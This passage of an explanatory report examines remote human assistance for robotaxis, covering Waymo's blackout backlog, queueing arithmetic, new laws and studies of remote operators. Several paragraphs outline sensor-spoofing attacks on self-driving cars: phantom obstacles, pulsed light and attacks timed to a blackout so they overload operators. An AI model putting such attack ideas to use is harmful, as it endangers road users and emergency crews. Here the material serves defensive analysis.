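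According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities regulator, some signals were out by noon without notable problems for the fleet. At about 5 pm, requests to its agents rose well above their usual level, and agents took longer to answer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops there of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of those stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it.

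The count also includes vehicles held up by ordinary traffic, so slow answers did not cause all of those stops. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) account of a city hearing on the disruption, at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. Waymo said at the hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews.

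A backlog can grow quickly once requests exceed capacity. Suppose 70 agents each need 20 seconds per request, so together they can answer 210 a minute. If 250 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 40 vehicles a minute. After ten minutes, 400 vehicles are waiting, and a new request takes nearly two minutes to reach an agent. In practice, fewer agents may be available, because Waymo certifies them separately for different kinds of request.

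Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and an agent who helps each vehicle separately may not know which one has to move first.

An attack at one junction would probably affect far fewer vehicles than a citywide blackout, so it is less likely to overload the agents. But an attack that stopped vehicles during a blackout or a major road closure would add to an existing queue.

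Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Similar alerts could help detect attacks if several vehicles sent requests about the same empty stretch of road. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out so that vehicles there send fewer requests. This prevents a backlog, but it also gives people fewer chances to notice a mistake.

Lawmakers have begun to address staffing. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that California will require stronger operator support from 2028 and allow local penalties when a robotaxi obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. Rogers's *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (2026) describes a Washington, D.C., bill that would have let the city set the ratio of remote operators to vehicles. A council committee voted the bill down on 12 November (Bash, *Legislation to bring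 autonomous vehicles to DC fails*, 2026). Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance.

### Experiments with remote operators

Handling several requests at once is hard even without an attack. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people guided simulated vehicles through road works. One to four vehicles requested help at the same moment, and participants had 120 seconds to get them all through. They guided each vehicle by drawing a path with the mouse, placing points for it to follow, or choosing from paths the system offered.

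Participants could handle several requests at once, but they performed worse when they did. Pilot tests had shown that handling four at once was highly demanding. Participants preferred choosing from the offered paths, and they resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw a path themselves.

The simulation had no network delay, and the participants weren't professional operators. The vehicles avoided collisions but didn't check whether a path led out of the road works, so the task depended more on the person than it would at a company whose vehicles check each suggestion.

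The preferred method could be a weakness during an attack. If the software detects a wall that isn't there, every path it offers may go around the wall. The operator would then have to reject all the paths instead of picking the best one, which is probably slower and easier to get wrong under time pressure.

In remote driving, the operator watches the road the whole time, so the vehicle doesn't need to request help. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, studied remote driving on public roads in Las Vegas. Twenty-five trainees of the company Vay drove cars from a control station with three screens, a steering wheel and pedals. A safety driver in each car took over when the trainee made a mistake.

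Over 14,292 km, safety drivers intervened 183 times because of the remote drivers' errors, or about once every 78 km. Common errors included braking late for traffic signs and reacting impatiently to other road users. Interventions were most common in a trainee's first 200 km and became much less frequent with experience. The conditions were fairly easy, with daylight, no rain and speed limits of 35 mph or less. Because the remote drivers were all trainees, the rate probably overstates how often a qualified remote driver would need intervention.

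A remote driver who steers by camera video would still see a pedestrian hidden from the LiDAR, and could brake without waiting for a request. But pulsed light could spoil that video, and a projected figure might make the remote driver brake too. Network delay also matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. Colley and colleagues cite earlier work that concluded it would be unsafe to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds, and that a remote takeover should happen below 10 mph or after the vehicle has pulled over. Tesla's limits are consistent with that conclusion.

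The experiments show that people make mistakes when several vehicles need help or when they drive using a screen. Neither tested operators against spoofed perceptions, so they don't measure how often an operator would recognise a phantom or notice a pedestrian missing from the 3D map.
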